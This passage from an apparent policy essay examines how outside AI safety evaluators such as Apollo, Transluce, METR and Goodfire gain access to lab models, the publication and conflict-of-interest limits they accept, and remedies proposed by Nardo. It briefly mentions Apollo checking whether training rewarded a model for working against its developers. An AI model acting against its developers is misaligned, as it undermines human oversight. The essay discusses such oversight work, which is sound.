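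Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over access is sharper. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that six Apollo staff would spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use. By December 4, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That would leave most of Apollo's question unanswered, because studying one part of a training run might show whether that training rewarded a model for working against its developers, but not whether models have tried to do so in everyday use at OpenAI. Apollo had planned two stages, so it could still get some of the missing access later, though four months doesn't leave much time.

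Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She thinks conversations with staff matter because evaluators learn from them what they are missing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

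OpenAI says it is giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. All of that can be true while the September promise remains unmet. Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening and thinks OpenAI picked good partners, but points out that OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He worries that the company is quietly retreating from the pledge.

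A funder comparing a visit like this with a lab job has to look at how long the visit lasts and what the visitors can work on. Six weeks is 12% of a year. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI, while a five-person lab team works 60 in a year. If OpenAI let each Apollo visitor use $600 of tokens a day, the total would be about $300,000, three times the nonprofit's annual budget. But they could use the tokens only for the agreed assessment, and only until the pilot ended.

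### What the help costs

An outside group that accepts access usually accepts limits on what it can publish. Under OpenAI's 2025 sample contract, even the terms of the agreement were confidential, which may be one reason evaluators hesitate to say what access they have. The contract's limits on publishing model output covered only models that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date.

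The new pilots are better in this respect. Apollo and Transluce can describe the conditions they work under and say how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people who oversee the company will see them even if the public doesn't.

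The release lag makes the ban on publishing results about internal-only models a serious limit. The public most needs outside evidence about models it can't test itself, but Transluce can publish results only about released models.

Access also gives outside researchers an incentive to soften their criticism of a lab. Two researchers debated this online after one disclosed that Anthropic had given him employee-level access to its models while he worked elsewhere. He thought that an outsider with no salary or shares from the lab has a much smaller conflict of interest than an employee. The other thought that most of the conflict remains, because someone who hopes to keep or regain access will be slower to criticise. They agreed that their disagreement rested mostly on intuition. Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do, addresses part of the problem, but access can be worth more to a safety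 researcher than a fee.

Goodfire is the clearest case. Mowshowitz says its pilot looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which is a sign of independence, but a group that might sell itself to a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with that lab.

The same few groups keep getting access to the labs. METR has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and says it has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo had published joint work with OpenAI before its pilot. Labs have sensible reasons to choose people they know, since they have to trust visitors with secrets. OpenAI, for example, vets each member of Transluce's team. But a five-person nonprofit with no track record is unlikely to get a place, and so is a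 group whose work the lab would rather not see done. If only a few evaluators gain access, the average gap may shrink without much change for most outside groups.

### Nardo's remedies

In a follow-up to the post on model access, Nardo goes through about ten ways to close the gap and thinks none of them is great, mostly because they seem unlikely to last. Nardo counts access as equal when outsiders would rather work 20% faster with the models they have than switch to the ones lab staff use. For the nonprofit, that is roughly the choice between hiring a sixth researcher and getting the lab's models. Funders could ask groups which they would choose, and a $1,000 credit seems unlikely to change the answer.

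Nardo prefers that outside groups persuade lab employees that their work deserves access, while also making the case to policymakers and the public. Special access has generally come through individual employees or small teams, negotiated separately each time. This approach requires few resources, but lab leaders may not keep their promises to sympathetic staff. It also won't work for groups trying to show that the lab is reckless, though such groups may be among the most useful.

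Governments could compel labs to give access, though they may also be the obstacle, as when the Commerce Department had Fable 5 withdrawn. The EU's Code of Practice calls for evaluation teams to get at least 20 business days for most tasks, twice what METR had with Mythos 5.1. It also calls for them to get resources that include computing and engineering support. Nardo thinks it reasonable to read this as a right to use the best models as workers, as well as to test them. The wording doesn't mention AI labour, so a lab could easily dispute that reading. But agents now do much of the engineering at labs, so an evaluator without them arguably has less engineering support than the lab's own team.

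Nardo also wants labs to write down who can get access, even if they remain free to change the policy openly. A lab anxious to look impartial may then choose narrower rules than it follows informally. A dedicated organisation could negotiate on behalf of many small groups. A written policy and a shared negotiator would probably help the five-person nonprofit most, because it has few contacts inside the labs. Senior lab employees told Nardo that better security at outside groups was the most promising step. Nardo doubts this, because METR and the UK AI Security Institute have good security and still haven't been allowed to use internal models as workers.

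Nardo thinks the longest-lasting remedy would be for philanthropists to buy a data centre and rent it only to a lab that shares its best models. This is also the most expensive remedy. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion buys about 26 megawatts. If Anthropic earns $60 million a year per megawatt from inference, that capacity could bring it about $1.6 billion a year, which would give the owner bargaining power during a shortage. But $1.6 billion is only about 2% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, and the owner's advantage would shrink if the shortage ended. The arrangement would not help if a government had forbidden the lab to share the model.

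A cheaper version of this idea is to trade research for access. Nardo rejects the extreme form, in which groups would keep safety results secret until labs gave them access in exchange. It seems more sensible for a group that does work a lab wants to ask for access for its whole staff, on all its projects.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, has proposed "pseudo-employees" who would have laptops, Slack and access to internal models but no shares in the company. There is a precedent in banking, where some regulators work full-time in the main offices of the banks they supervise. Nardo likes the idea but expects a low cap, perhaps 5% of a lab's workforce. At Anthropic, which has about 5,000 employees, that would be at most 250 people, or fifty teams the size of the nonprofit. Pseudo-employees would probably have to sign strict confidentiality agreements, and could work with only one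 lab.

If all of this fails, Nardo thinks the best workaround is for outsiders to join the labs, which he calls "pretty sad". The nonprofit's five researchers would get the models, tokens and early access, but they would give up their neutrality and some of their freedom to say what they find.
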